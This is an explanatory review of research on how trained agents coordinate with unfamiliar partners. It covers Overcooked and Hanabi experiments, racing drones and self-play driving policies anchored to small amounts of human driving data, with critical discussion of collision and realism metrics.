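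| | Uphill-rule car arrives first | First-come car arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| **Uphill-rule car is going uphill** | It goes, the other waits | Both go and crash |
| **Uphill-rule car is going downhill** | Both wait | It waits, the other goes |

If the four cases are equally common, a quarter of these meetings end in a crash and a quarter in a standoff. With the narrow-street scores used earlier, where each car loses 100 points in a crash, a car averages 0.5 points with cars from its own town and −25 with cars from the other town. Neither town could have found the problem by testing its own cars with each other, no matter how long they tested.

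### Cross-play and zero-shot coordination

Cross-play means testing an agent with partners from outside its own training. J(x, y) is the average score when policy x plays with policy y, so policy A has the self-play score J(A, A), and policies A and B have the cross-play score J(A, B). Usually A and B come from separate training runs of the same algorithm that differ only in the random numbers that set each network's starting values. If J(A, A) and J(B, B) are high but J(A, B) is low, the two policies have learned incompatible conventions.

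Agents can do far worse with strangers than with their own copies. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, used a game in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to share out the goals, and any of them works. Agents trained with ordinary self-play scored 990 with their own copies and 77 in cross-play.

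The wider problem is zero-shot coordination, which means doing well with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting, without prior agreement. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, defined it as the problem of finding a training method that several designers could all use when they build agents separately and can't agree on what the agents should do. Their example was driverless cars from several firms meeting in unfamiliar traffic. This is easier than coordinating with people, because it assumes that everyone on the road has trained to meet strangers.

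The same kind of training produced champions at chess and Go, even though those programs had never met their human opponents either. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain that an opponent's mistakes help the machine, while a partner's mistakes hurt both players. They illustrate this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the machine picks the move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the machine picks the move that will earn both players 8 points if the human replies perfectly, but the human makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst result available.

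Competition also pushes a learner to keep changing its strategy, because an opponent can exploit any habit it forms. Two cooperating copies do not face this pressure. Once they have found one arrangement that works, neither gains by trying another alone, so they may never discover the others.

### Cooking with strangers

Most experiments with human partners use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and serve it, which earns both players 20 points. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks have to divide up the work and keep out of each other's way.

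Carroll's team built five such kitchens and recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each. They used behaviour cloning to make two simple imitations of a human player, each from half of the recordings. The first served as a training partner and the second as a test partner. They then compared three kinds of agent: one trained by self-play, one trained within a small population of agents, and one trained by reinforcement learning with the first imitation. The first two kinds did far worse with the test partner than with copies of themselves.

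The team then recruited 60 people online and paired each of them with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the imitation human scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) after Carroll and colleagues discarded 41 games that were broken off or in which the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage falls just short of significance (p = 0.06). The second result deserves some weight because people also test machines' limits outside experiments.

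One kitchen is a ring, where two cooks work well together if both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. The self-play agents usually moved as if both cooks would go in one particular direction during each part of the job. People had no fixed preference, so the agents kept walking into them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the upper of two pots. When a person started filling the lower one, the agent stood beside the upper pot, waiting for soup.

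People did learn to work around these habits, which is probably one reason the gap was smaller with real people than with the imitation. A team can therefore score well even when the person is doing all the adapting. This is a nuisance in a cooking game, but on a road the person may get only one chance to work out how to adapt to the car.

### Removing arbitrary conventions

Practising with models that imitate people requires recordings of people, so researchers have also looked for methods that don't need them. Hu's team proposed preventing agents from relying on arbitrary choices.

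Two strangers must each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play, that is, with their own copies, settle on one of the 1-point levers, but separate training runs settle on different ones. Two strangers who each pick among the nine at random will match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The sensible choice is the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out.

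Other-Play turns this reasoning into a training method. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that change nothing that matters, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Self-play looks for the policy π that maximises J(π, π). Other-Play instead maximises

E[J(π, φ(π))]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π) is the same policy with its labels swapped accordingly. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every round. A convention that depends on the labels then fails in training, where failure is cheap.

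Hu and colleagues paired separately trained agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on hints. The maximum score is 25. Agents from one leading self-play method scored 23.97 with themselves but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other runs, some of which had slightly different networks. The agents had developed private codes, so one hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner read the hint as "play your second". Shuffling the colours during training raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Training agents to predict which of their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65 on its own. Combining the two changes raised it to 22.07, with almost no loss in self-play.

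Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of games, respectively. The sample is small, but each of the 20 decks was used with both agents, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of them.

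The self-play agent in this trial also shows how cross-play scores can mislead. It averaged 20.99 with its siblings, agents trained in the same way from different random numbers, but only 9.15 with people. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen. All the training runs may arrive at the same habit, such as always rotating clockwise, so the agents score well together without being able to adapt to anyone. A good cross-play score is therefore only weak evidence that an agent will succeed with people, though a bad one is good evidence that it will fail.

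On the hill, Other-Play would favour the first-come rule, as long as the slope doesn't affect how the cars move. Mirroring the street swaps uphill and downhill, so a car that follows the uphill rule would keep meeting partners for whom the rule is reversed. Mirroring doesn't change who arrived first. But the same logic would also reject keeping to the right, which is just as arbitrary. Human drivers already have a convention for this, which varies by country, and a car has to follow it. Other-Play suits agents that share no history. It also requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and those of a city are much harder to identify than those of a pack of cards.

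### Practising with varied partners

A second approach leaves the conventions in place and trains the agent with partners that follow many different ones. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, called their version Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play and kept three snapshots of each, from before it had learned anything, from halfway and from the end. They then froze all 96 snapshots and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from this pool. Because the partners no longer learned, the new agent had to do all the adapting.

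Including the unskilled snapshots in training made a large difference. With a partner that imitated human play, agents trained with the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game, while those trained only with finished experts delivered 4.7. With a partner that moved at random, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0. An agent trained only with experts plays poorly when its partner hesitates, and people playing this game stood still much of the time. Training with more partners also helped, up to a point. Agents trained with 4 partners delivered 8.4 soups, compared with 10.6 for 32 partners and 10.8 for 128.

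In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other kind, including agents that had practised with an imitation human, and participants preferred it as a partner. Agents trained with the imitation human again beat self-play agents, this time clearly (p < 0.001), which strengthens the earlier result from Carroll's team. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around a person, while others got "stuck" until the person moved.

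Training with varied partners only helps if they differ in the ways people do. All 32 partners had trained to earn the same points, so they varied in method and skill but not in what they wanted, whereas the people around a household robot would often want different things. A follow-up paper, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions to the pot anyway, producing a mixture that is worth nothing to either player.

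*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) set out to vary the conventions themselves. In its study, 25 people played with four kinds of agent in the ring kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately diverse conventions scored higher than an expert human partner, and the difference was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.045). People's behaviour clearly matched one convention in 2,349 of 5,000 situations that this agent met while playing with them, and fitted no single convention well in the rest.

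Driving researchers had used a simple form of partner variety quite early. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020) trained cars to merge in simulated traffic that included many rule-following cars as well as learners. The cars in Christoph Killing's narrow-street experiment of 2021 also met partners of varying temperament, but all of them shared one network and whatever conventions it had found. Their success rate is therefore a self-play score, J(A, A), and does not measure how well they would have driven among cars with a different convention, such as first come, first served.

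### Practising in varied places

In 2019, Carroll's team wondered whether training an agent in many different kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha's team tested this idea with a method they call Cross-Environment Cooperation. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens and trained a single agent in a stream of them by plain self-play, so it practised only with its own copy. They left the five standard kitchens out of its training.

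The reasoning is that an agent that always works in one kitchen can memorise a routine, such as walking to the third square from the left and pressing a button, and its copy will have memorised the matching half. If the kitchen changes every time, no such routine works, and the agent has to respond to where the pot and the other cook are. Fictitious Co-Play and another strong method, E3T, each trained in a single kitchen, scored nothing on 100 new kitchens, which fits this explanation.

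Eighty people then played in the two hardest standard kitchens, 40 in each. The results split in a way that matters for safety:

- On points, the new agent beat Fictitious Co-Play but fell short of E3T, which had trained in the kitchen it was tested in.
- On collisions, the new agent bumped into people less often than any other.
- In the questionnaires, people rated it the least frustrating partner and the best at adapting to them.

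Jha and colleagues noticed that the agent tended to step out of a person's way even when doing so lost points. Ranking the agents by team score, the standard measure in this field, gave a different order from ranking them by number of collisions. In a real kitchen with hot soup, the collision ranking would be the one to use. The comparison is limited, though, because a collision in Overcooked delays players only for a moment, so neither the agents nor the people had much reason to avoid one.

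Generating new kitchens requires a simulator that can be modified, but Kang and colleagues get a similar effect without one. They pick a random situation in the game, such as standing on a certain square, and penalise the training partners for getting into it. The partners have to find another way to do the job, as they would if a box were blocking that square. A new agent then practises with these partners as well as with its own copies. In the game with four goals, where self-play agents' scores fell from 990 with their own copies to 77 in cross-play, this agent scored 982 with itself and 957 in cross-play. Kang and colleagues also tested the method in Overcooked with human partners and report that the agent coordinates well with them.

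### Programs written by language models

The newest results come from a different approach, in which large language models write the policies as ordinary computer programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), published at the end of November, each model received the rules of the game and the goal of working well with unknown partners. It wrote a program, watched the program play with a copy of itself, and revised it. It had no access to the simulator's source code or to programs from other runs.

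The test was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game in which players may have to share information or agree on a convention during play. The table gives average scores across the six kitchens in Overcooked V2. A negative score means penalties outweighed the points earned.

| Method | With its own partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
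| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Both older methods did well on the games their inventors first tried them on, but they nearly fail here. The programs, by contrast, perform almost as well with strangers as with their own copies, and they also cooperate with programs written by other companies' models. This is probably because the models all learned from human writing, so separate runs start with similar assumptions about what a sensible cook would do, whereas neural networks in self-play start with random numbers. Chirra and colleagues found that the programs took on complementary roles and formed conventions with a new partner during the game. Memorization of the benchmark is unlikely to explain these results, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six kitchens.

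This is quite surprising for a field that had expected to need better learning algorithms. Reinforcement learning is still useful, though. In Hanabi, the programs were weaker than the best trained networks, and the best results came from a hybrid that trained by self-play while staying close to what a program would do. The hybrid also scored highest with bots trained on records of human games and with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players, both used as stand-ins for people. No live person took part, and a kitchen grid with about six possible moves is far simpler than a street.

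### Racing drones

In all these games, an agent that makes a mistake loses points. The most demanding physical test so far used small racing drones, which break when they collide. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes this test, a collaboration between Google DeepMind and the Robotics and Perception Group at the University of Zurich.

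The drones weigh 220 grams and fly three laps of a 75-metre indoor course with seven gates, each 1.5 metres square, at up to 22 metres per second (79 km/h). A gate has room for about one drone on the fastest line, so flying through it is like driving fast down a narrow street. Drones also disturb each other without touching, because each one pushes a column of turbulent air downwards. The simulator included a rough model of this downwash.

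Every 0.02 seconds, a drone's policy receives the drone's position, speed and orientation, the location of the next gates, and the relative position and velocity of every competitor. The drone gains reward for progress towards the next gate and for its place in the race, and loses reward for turning violently and for coming within 20 centimetres of another drone. Hitting something brings a further penalty and usually ends the drone's race.

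The team compared five ways of training, all of them based on PPO. The first four differ in whom the learner races against:

| Training method | Opponents during training | Average lap in mixed races |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | None, and it cannot observe others | 4.93 s |
| Independent learning | Three others, all learning at the same time | 5.02 s |
| Fictitious self-play | Past versions of itself | 5.06 s |
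| League play | Past versions of itself and a fixed set of other policies | 4.96 s |

League play means training against a pool of different opponents, including old versions of the learner and agents trained by other methods. DeepMind had used it earlier for the video game StarCraft II. Here the program saved a copy of the learner every 100 rounds of training, which gave about 55 past versions by the end. It chose opponents from these versions 75% of the time, with newer ones more likely, and otherwise from a league of 20 fixed policies. Four of those were single-agent racers, which fly at full speed and ignore everyone, and the other 16 came from independent learners at various stages of training. The fifth method was league play with a simpler network, which received information about its opponents as one long list in a fixed order. It did badly and hit gates more often than opponents,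 so how a policy takes in information about others matters as well as whom it trains with.

The main comparison used a pool of 20 policies, four from each of five methods, and drew 1,000 line-ups of four from it. Each line-up raced 64 times from different starting positions, making 64,000 simulated races. Single-agent policies took the most first places but failed to finish most of their races. Fictitious self-play completed about 80% of the distance on average. League play completed more of the distance than any other method and was only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than the single-agent policies. Most crashes were between drones. League play had some advantage, because two of the five kinds of policy in the pool had appeared in its training but not in fictitious self-play's. But that is also the argument for a league, which lets agents practise against the sorts of strangers their designers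 expect them to meet.

### When the copies are the strangers

In a second set of simulated races, each policy flew against copies of itself, with one to eight drones on the course. Copies of a single-agent policy all took the same line, and in races of four they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate.

Four drones that trained together as independent learners almost never collided, because each had learned its own line through the course and the lines fitted together. When four copies of the same drone raced, completion dropped to about 60%. This reverses the usual pattern, since the drones worked well with the partners they knew but worse with their own copies, which they had not met in training. An agent's ability to cope with a partner depends on which agents it trained with, and being identical doesn't help if two agents both expect to take the inside line.

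Fictitious self-play and league play both had completion rates of about 90% with four drones, the number they had trained with. League play did better than fictitious self-play with more drones, but its rate still fell to 56% with eight. A policy can therefore fail because it has more partners, even if none of them is of a new kind.

The widely quoted claim that league play halves collisions also comes from these races. Averaged over all the numbers of drones, league-play policies crashed in 23.3% of cases and single-agent policies in 78.0%, a drop of 55 percentage points, or 70%. But the single-agent policies cannot observe other drones, so any training that made the others visible would produce much of the improvement. The comparison with fictitious self-play is a better measure of the league's own effect, and it shows a much smaller gap.

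### Nine races against one pilot

The team then flew the league-play policy on real drones, without further training, against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. The table shows how much of the three-lap race each side completed on average before crashing or finishing.

| Race | League-play drones | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% (13 runs) | 100% (10 runs) |
| One drone against the pilot | 100% (5 races) | 53% |
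| Three drones against the pilot | 92% (4 races) | 58% |
| Four drones, no pilot | 91% (3 races) | – |

The figure for four drones without a pilot is very close to the 90% from simulation, which is good evidence that the simulator had captured what mattered. The drones' best time for the full race was 16.07 seconds, against 17.11 for the pilot flying alone. In the one-against-one races, a drone touched the pilot's drone in mid-air once. In the races with three drones, none touched the pilot's, but two hit each other, which let the pilot finish second.

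The experiment by Geles and colleagues supports much less than they conclude. They claim that training among varied artificial agents leads to safer interaction with humans, and that the resulting drones are predictable and conservative enough to serve as a model for machines in shared spaces.

One contact in nine races is compatible with a true contact rate from under 1% to nearly 50%. The same pilot, Schaepper, flew in all nine races and faced only the league-play policy, so it is unknown whether he would have had more collisions with drones trained by fictitious self-play. The evidence that league play makes a difference comes entirely from races without human pilots.

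The races also gave the drones few chances to hit him. He was usually behind them, took growing risks to catch up, and mostly crashed into gates or lost control. Geles's team points out that in a duel the danger of collision nearly disappears once the machine is in front. Their drones started well and stayed ahead, but a driverless car can't make itself safe by outrunning everyone else on the road.

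Forty-two cameras around the hall tracked every drone up to 400 times a second, and the policy received the position and velocity of each competitor, including Schaepper. The team added noise and missing readings in training. Schaepper had the view from a camera on his own drone, which is closer to what a car or household robot has.

The goal matters too. Geles's team describe the behaviour as emerging without explicit safety constraints. No separate layer overrules the policy, but the reward penalises both closeness and crashes, so the designers did ask for caution, though very little. At 22 metres per second, a drone flying straight at a gate earns 0.44 per step for progress. The penalty for closeness exceeds this only when the nearest drone is within about 1.5 centimetres of the collision threshold, although the risk of a crash gives the policy some reason to stay further away. The drones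 also learned to block opponents, and Schaepper said that the tight pack made it hard to anticipate and plan an overtaking move. Blocking is fair in a race, but it would not be conservative behaviour around a cyclist.

Finally, Schaepper was steering a drone from outside the course, so no contact could have hurt him. He was an expert with two hours of practice on a track he knew, and he had the same goal as the machines, to finish first. Strangers in a street include children, people who are lost and people who have stopped to look at a phone. A league of 20 racing policies contains nothing that behaves like them. Geles's team suggest adding models of human behaviour to the league, but this would again require recordings of people.

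## How much human data makes self-taught driving fit human habits?

A driving policy can learn almost everything through self-play with its own copies, while a small amount of recorded human driving steers it towards habits that people share. Self-taught cars need some correction of this kind. Sisask and colleagues found that their Tartu policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, and although copies of a policy usually cooperate, unfamiliar drivers may not.

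In a method called anchoring, researchers first fit a policy to recorded human driving by behaviour cloning. They then freeze this anchor policy and train another policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from what the anchor would do in the same situation. The anchor is used only for this comparison and does not drive any of the cars during self-play.

### The penalty

In its usual form, training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

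L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E[ D_KL( τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary self-play loss, which falls as the policy makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In the second term, τ is the anchor, π_θ is the policy in training, o is what the car observes, and E is the average over the situations that the policy's own driving leads to. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the method is plain self-play, and when it is very high, the policy does little but copy the anchor.

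D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) ln( τ(a) / π(a) )

The sum runs over all the actions a, and it is zero only if both policies give every action the same probability. Suppose the anchor, facing an oncoming car on the narrow street, waits with probability 0.8 and goes with probability 0.2. A policy that waits half the time has a divergence of 0.19. One that waits only 5% of the time has a divergence of 1.91, about ten times as much. The policy can therefore depart slightly from human habits with little penalty, but a large departure must earn enough extra reward to outweigh a much larger penalty.

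Unlike plain behaviour cloning, which learns only from recorded situations, anchoring applies its penalty in every situation the policy reaches. But recordings of ordinary driving contain few near-misses, so the anchor has to extrapolate when a crash is close, and its guidance is probably least reliable then.

### From a board game to the road

Researchers have tried anchoring in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances. Agents trained by self-play alone developed conventions that worked poorly with human partners. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the agents coordinated better with people after researchers penalised them for straying from a model of human play.

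In 2024, Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky applied the idea to simulated driving. Their policies became more human-like and coordinated better with replayed drivers. But the simulator ran only 2,000 steps a second, and 140 million steps of practice in 200 scenes took five days. This made it hard to test how much human data the method needs.

In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger anchor, a large imitation model trained on about 500,000 nine-second scenes, or 52 days of traffic. The anchor receives the whole scene, while each car's policy receives only what is within 50 metres. The finished policy is about 50 times smaller than the anchor and runs nearly ten times faster. Chang's team wanted simulated road users that need little compute for testing vehicles, and Applied Intuition's own account of the work, also titled *SPACeR*, describes adding them to the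 company's simulation products.

The team also tried a reward for choosing actions that the anchor considers likely. On its own, this reward helped little because it pushed the policy towards the single most common action, and human driving is more varied. Most of the improvement came from the divergence penalty. When the team kept that penalty but dropped the reward for reaching a destination, the driving became slightly more realistic.

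Chang's team put the two policies in the opposite order, D_KL(π ‖ τ). If people pass an object in a wide lane equally often on the left and right, a policy that goes left 99% of the time has a divergence of 1.61 under D_KL(τ ‖ π) and 0.64 under Chang's version. The penalty under D_KL(τ ‖ π) grows without limit as the policy gives up an option that people use. Chang's version never exceeds 0.69 in this example, but it rises steeply when the policy takes actions that people almost never take, a property that seems more useful for safety. The order may matter less in practice, because Chang's team tried both when they reran the 2024 method and their main conclusions stayed the same.

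The quality of the anchor also mattered surprisingly little. One small anchor scored 0.64 on Waymo's realism metric, which measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The policy trained with it scored 0.73, about the same as policies trained with much better anchors.

### Boston habits in Singapore

An anchor could also hinder driving where local habits differ from those it has learned. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested an extreme case with a method called NOMAD. They fitted an anchor to 3,200 scenes from Boston, about eight hours of driving, then ran anchored self-play on maps of Singapore, where people drive on the left.

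The training used no data on how people drive in Singapore. A program placed cars in the map's lanes, facing the correct way, and gave them destinations further along. Each car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. The unchanged Boston policy reached its destination in 42% of held-out Singapore scenes. After self-play, the best versions reached it in 87% to 94%. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 36% to 0.9%, and the share in which it collided fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

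These results partly answer an objection from Wu and colleagues, whose TerraZero policies learned without human driving data. They argue that an imitation penalty ties a policy to the recorded behaviour and stops self-play from exploring beyond it. In Singapore, the policy moved far enough from its anchor to change sides of the road. But raising λ made the driving more human-like and lowered the success rate. Self-play with no anchor reached the destination about 99% of the time, though it drove less realistically.

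Wang's team also ran the cross-play test described in the last section, pairing policies from five separate training runs. Success rates with partners from other runs were within half a percentage point of those with a policy's own copies. The team credits the shared anchor. This is sensible, since an anchor gives every run the same starting habits, but the test did not include unanchored policies for comparison. The held-out scenes also typically had three vehicles, with only about half of them moving, so conventions had few chances to clash.

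Wang and colleagues acknowledge that maps and traffic rules capture little of a city's driving culture, and that their realism measure does not directly cover horn use or courtesy gestures.

### Half an hour of driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues tested how little human data is enough, using a method they call spiced self-play. From each nine-second scene in Waymo's public dataset, they took only the track of the Waymo car itself, which an expert human was driving. They fitted separate anchors to sets of 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 scenes, or roughly 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving.

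They then trained policies by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The policy controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

In the main test, the policy replaced the Waymo car in 10,000 held-out scenes, while all other road users repeated their recorded paths. The tested car was counted as at fault in a collision if it was moving towards a road user in front of it. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the policy controlled every road user. The bottom row shows results for an imitation model of the kind Chang's team used as an anchor.

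| Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Collisions among its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain self-play) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 52 days (imitation only) | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

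With 30 minutes to 3 hours of human driving data, at-fault collisions fell to about a third of the rate for plain self-play. Using 30 hours did not reduce them further, though total collisions continued to fall.

So little human data is enough because the policy learned how to drive through self-play and needed the recordings only to indicate which of many workable styles people use. Driving alone in the same kind of test, the half-hour anchor reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, while the policy trained with it did so in 97%. This is like watching a few people play the lever game from the last section before choosing a lever.

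But the half hour covers only the demonstrated driving. The simulator also took starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, totaling 125 hours. When Cornelisse and colleagues kept the half hour of demonstrations but cut the number of scenes to ten, the at-fault rate rose from 0.7% to 14%. Positions and destinations are much cheaper to collect than good demonstrations, but a developer entering a new city would still need a source for them.

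The anchor also slowed the cars down. Unanchored cars finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, and anchored ones in 6.4. Discounting later rewards makes early arrival worth more, and nothing in plain self-play offset that incentive. In videos, the anchored cars kept longer gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions. Some of the drop in collisions may therefore be due to lower speed. The experiment can't separate the effect of speed from the anchor's other effects, because it did not include an unanchored policy with a penalty for rushing. It shows that anchoring improves on a very bare reward, but it is still unknown whether anchoring also improves on a detailed one, such as Gigaflow's nine-term reward.

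### What got worse

Anchored cars left the road about twice as often as unanchored ones, though most people would accept more clipped kerbs in return for fewer crashes. The share of scenes in which the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road rose only slightly, from 96.7% with plain self-play to 96.8% with half an hour of human data and 97.3% with three hours.

Anchored cars were also in more collisions that the rule did not count as their fault. The rate of these collisions, found by subtracting the at-fault column from the total, was 0.6% for plain self-play, 1.3% with half an hour of data and 2.5% with only 10 minutes, which is why total collisions rose in the 10-minute case. Many of these were probably replayed cars driving into the back of a slower one. A real driver might have braked, but cars that wait when people expect them to go do get hit from behind,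 and the at-fault rule mostly leaves out such crashes.

The crashes also seem to have become milder, although some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by how much the impact changed the tested car's velocity. They report a change above 15 mph in 23.3% of the unanchored policy's at-fault collisions and 2.0% of the anchored policy's. But they count 62 anchored collisions, of which one would be 1.6% and two would be 3.2%. The average they give for unanchored collisions, 2.1 metres per second, also conflicts with their other figures. If 23.3% of the changes exceed 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) and 61.6% exceed 5 mph (2.2 metres per second), the average must be at least 2.4 metres per second. The largest change halved, from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the 2.0% represents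 roughly one crash.

This measure also misses harm to people outside the car. In the formula, the tested car's change in velocity is the closing speed times 1.1 times m₂/(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ is the car's mass and m₂ is the mass of whatever it hits. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car's speed changes by only 0.7 metres per second, or 1.6 mph, so the crash would be recorded as mild even though it could easily kill the pedestrian.

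Harder scenes reduced the advantage further. These were the 200 held-out scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed other paths most often, each run ten times. With half an hour or more of human data, the at-fault rate was 2.1% to 2.8%, compared with 4.9% for plain self-play. The imitation model, at 2.7%, was now level with the anchored policies. When the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which at least let them brake, the rate fell to 3.8% for plain self-play and ranged from 2.2% to 3.6% for the anchored policies. The paper suggests that nine-second scenes contain too little interaction to teach difficult coordination.

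### What the realism score measures

The realism score comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest that began in 2023. The policy drives everyone in a recorded scene for eight seconds, 32 times over. The scoring program then collects nine features, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and distance to the road edge. For each feature, it sorts the simulated values into ranges and finds the share p that fell in the same range as the recorded driver's value at each moment t. Over T moments, the feature's score is

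m = exp( (1/T) Σ ln p_t )

Suppose a driver's actual speed fell in a range that holds half of the simulated speeds at one moment and an eighth of them at another. The speed score is then the square root of 1/2 × 1/8, or 0.25. The realism score is a weighted average of nine such scores, including the one for speed.

| Study | Plain self-play | Anchored self-play | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
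| Cornelisse and colleagues, Waymo scenes | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |
| Chang and colleagues, Waymo scenes, vehicles only | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.766 |
| Wang and colleagues, Singapore scenes | about 0.65–0.70 | 0.757–0.770 | 0.680 (Boston data), 0.701 (Singapore data) |

These figures are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different scenes and different versions of the score. Wang's team, for instance, gave collisions and leaving the road double the weight of other features, so together they made up about 36% of the total. They make up half of the total in the version Cornelisse examined in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*.

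Gigaflow's score of 0.62 does not fit into any of the rows. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared it with the contest's 2023 leaderboard and had to guess where each road user was heading, whereas Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues gave their policies the recorded destinations. The score is therefore not evidence that Gigaflow drives less like a person than a spiced policy does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also found that adding random noise to every position raised the score by two points, because the recordings contain sensor noise.

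The imitation model was the most human-like policy in both sets of Waymo scenes. But in the spiced self-play tests, its at-fault rate was more than twice that of the policy anchored to half an hour of driving. It also collided more often when driving among copies of itself, in 6.1% of cases compared with 0.2% for the anchored policy.

Part of the reason is that collisions are rare, so they have little effect on an average. In an experiment by Cornelisse, adding a collision to every run of otherwise perfect human driving lowered the score by 0.25. At that rate, a collision rate six percentage points higher lowers the score by only about 0.015. The imitation model could more than offset this by matching human speeds better in the other scenes.

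Errors in the recordings make the problem worse. Cornelisse checked 5,000 Waymo scenes and found apparent collisions in 4.2% of the tracks and apparent departures from the road in 16.3%, nearly all of them labelling mistakes. To get a perfect score, a policy has to collide where the recorded driver seems to have collided. An exact copy of the human driving with these events removed scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. In an example from Chang's team, a recorded car turned into a car park, while the simulated car continued straight along the road and received a low map score.

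A low score can still indicate a real fault. Plain self-play lost many of its points because its speed and acceleration differed from the recordings, and other drivers would notice those differences. Near the top of the scale, though, a higher score may only mean that a policy copies the mistakes in the recordings more closely.

### People who never react

Testing against human replay has a different weakness, because it can favor policies that never trained among cars that respond to them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues also trained policies against replayed traffic, with a single learner and no self-play. These policies had at-fault collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of replay scenes, a lower rate than any spiced policy. Among their own copies, the rate was 0.8% to 1.2%, higher than for spiced policies.

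The replayed people had reacted to the Waymo car's human driver when the scenes were recorded. If that driver slowed to let someone merge, the recording contains a merging car and a space for it. A policy that drives like the original driver fits into the scene, but one that drives differently, even if safely, may get hit. The anchors learned from Waymo's expert drivers, and the test put the policies in those drivers' place, so the new scenes suited a style of driving already familiar from training. Spiced self-play may have less of an advantage among drivers with other habits.

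Replay can also make a policy look worse than it is. When Wang's team switched from self-play to replayed traffic, NOMAD's success rate fell, probably because some of its merges depended on the other car making room, as a real driver might have done.

Even so, the test gives useful evidence about the fault that Sisask's team found in Tartu, because a car that gets through a scene safely when nobody helps it did not need help there. The rates are still far too high for a public street. The 10,000 scenes last at most 25 hours in total, so 62 at-fault collisions mean at least one about every 24 minutes. In some of those collisions, though, the car had almost no room to avoid a replayed vehicle that cut in.

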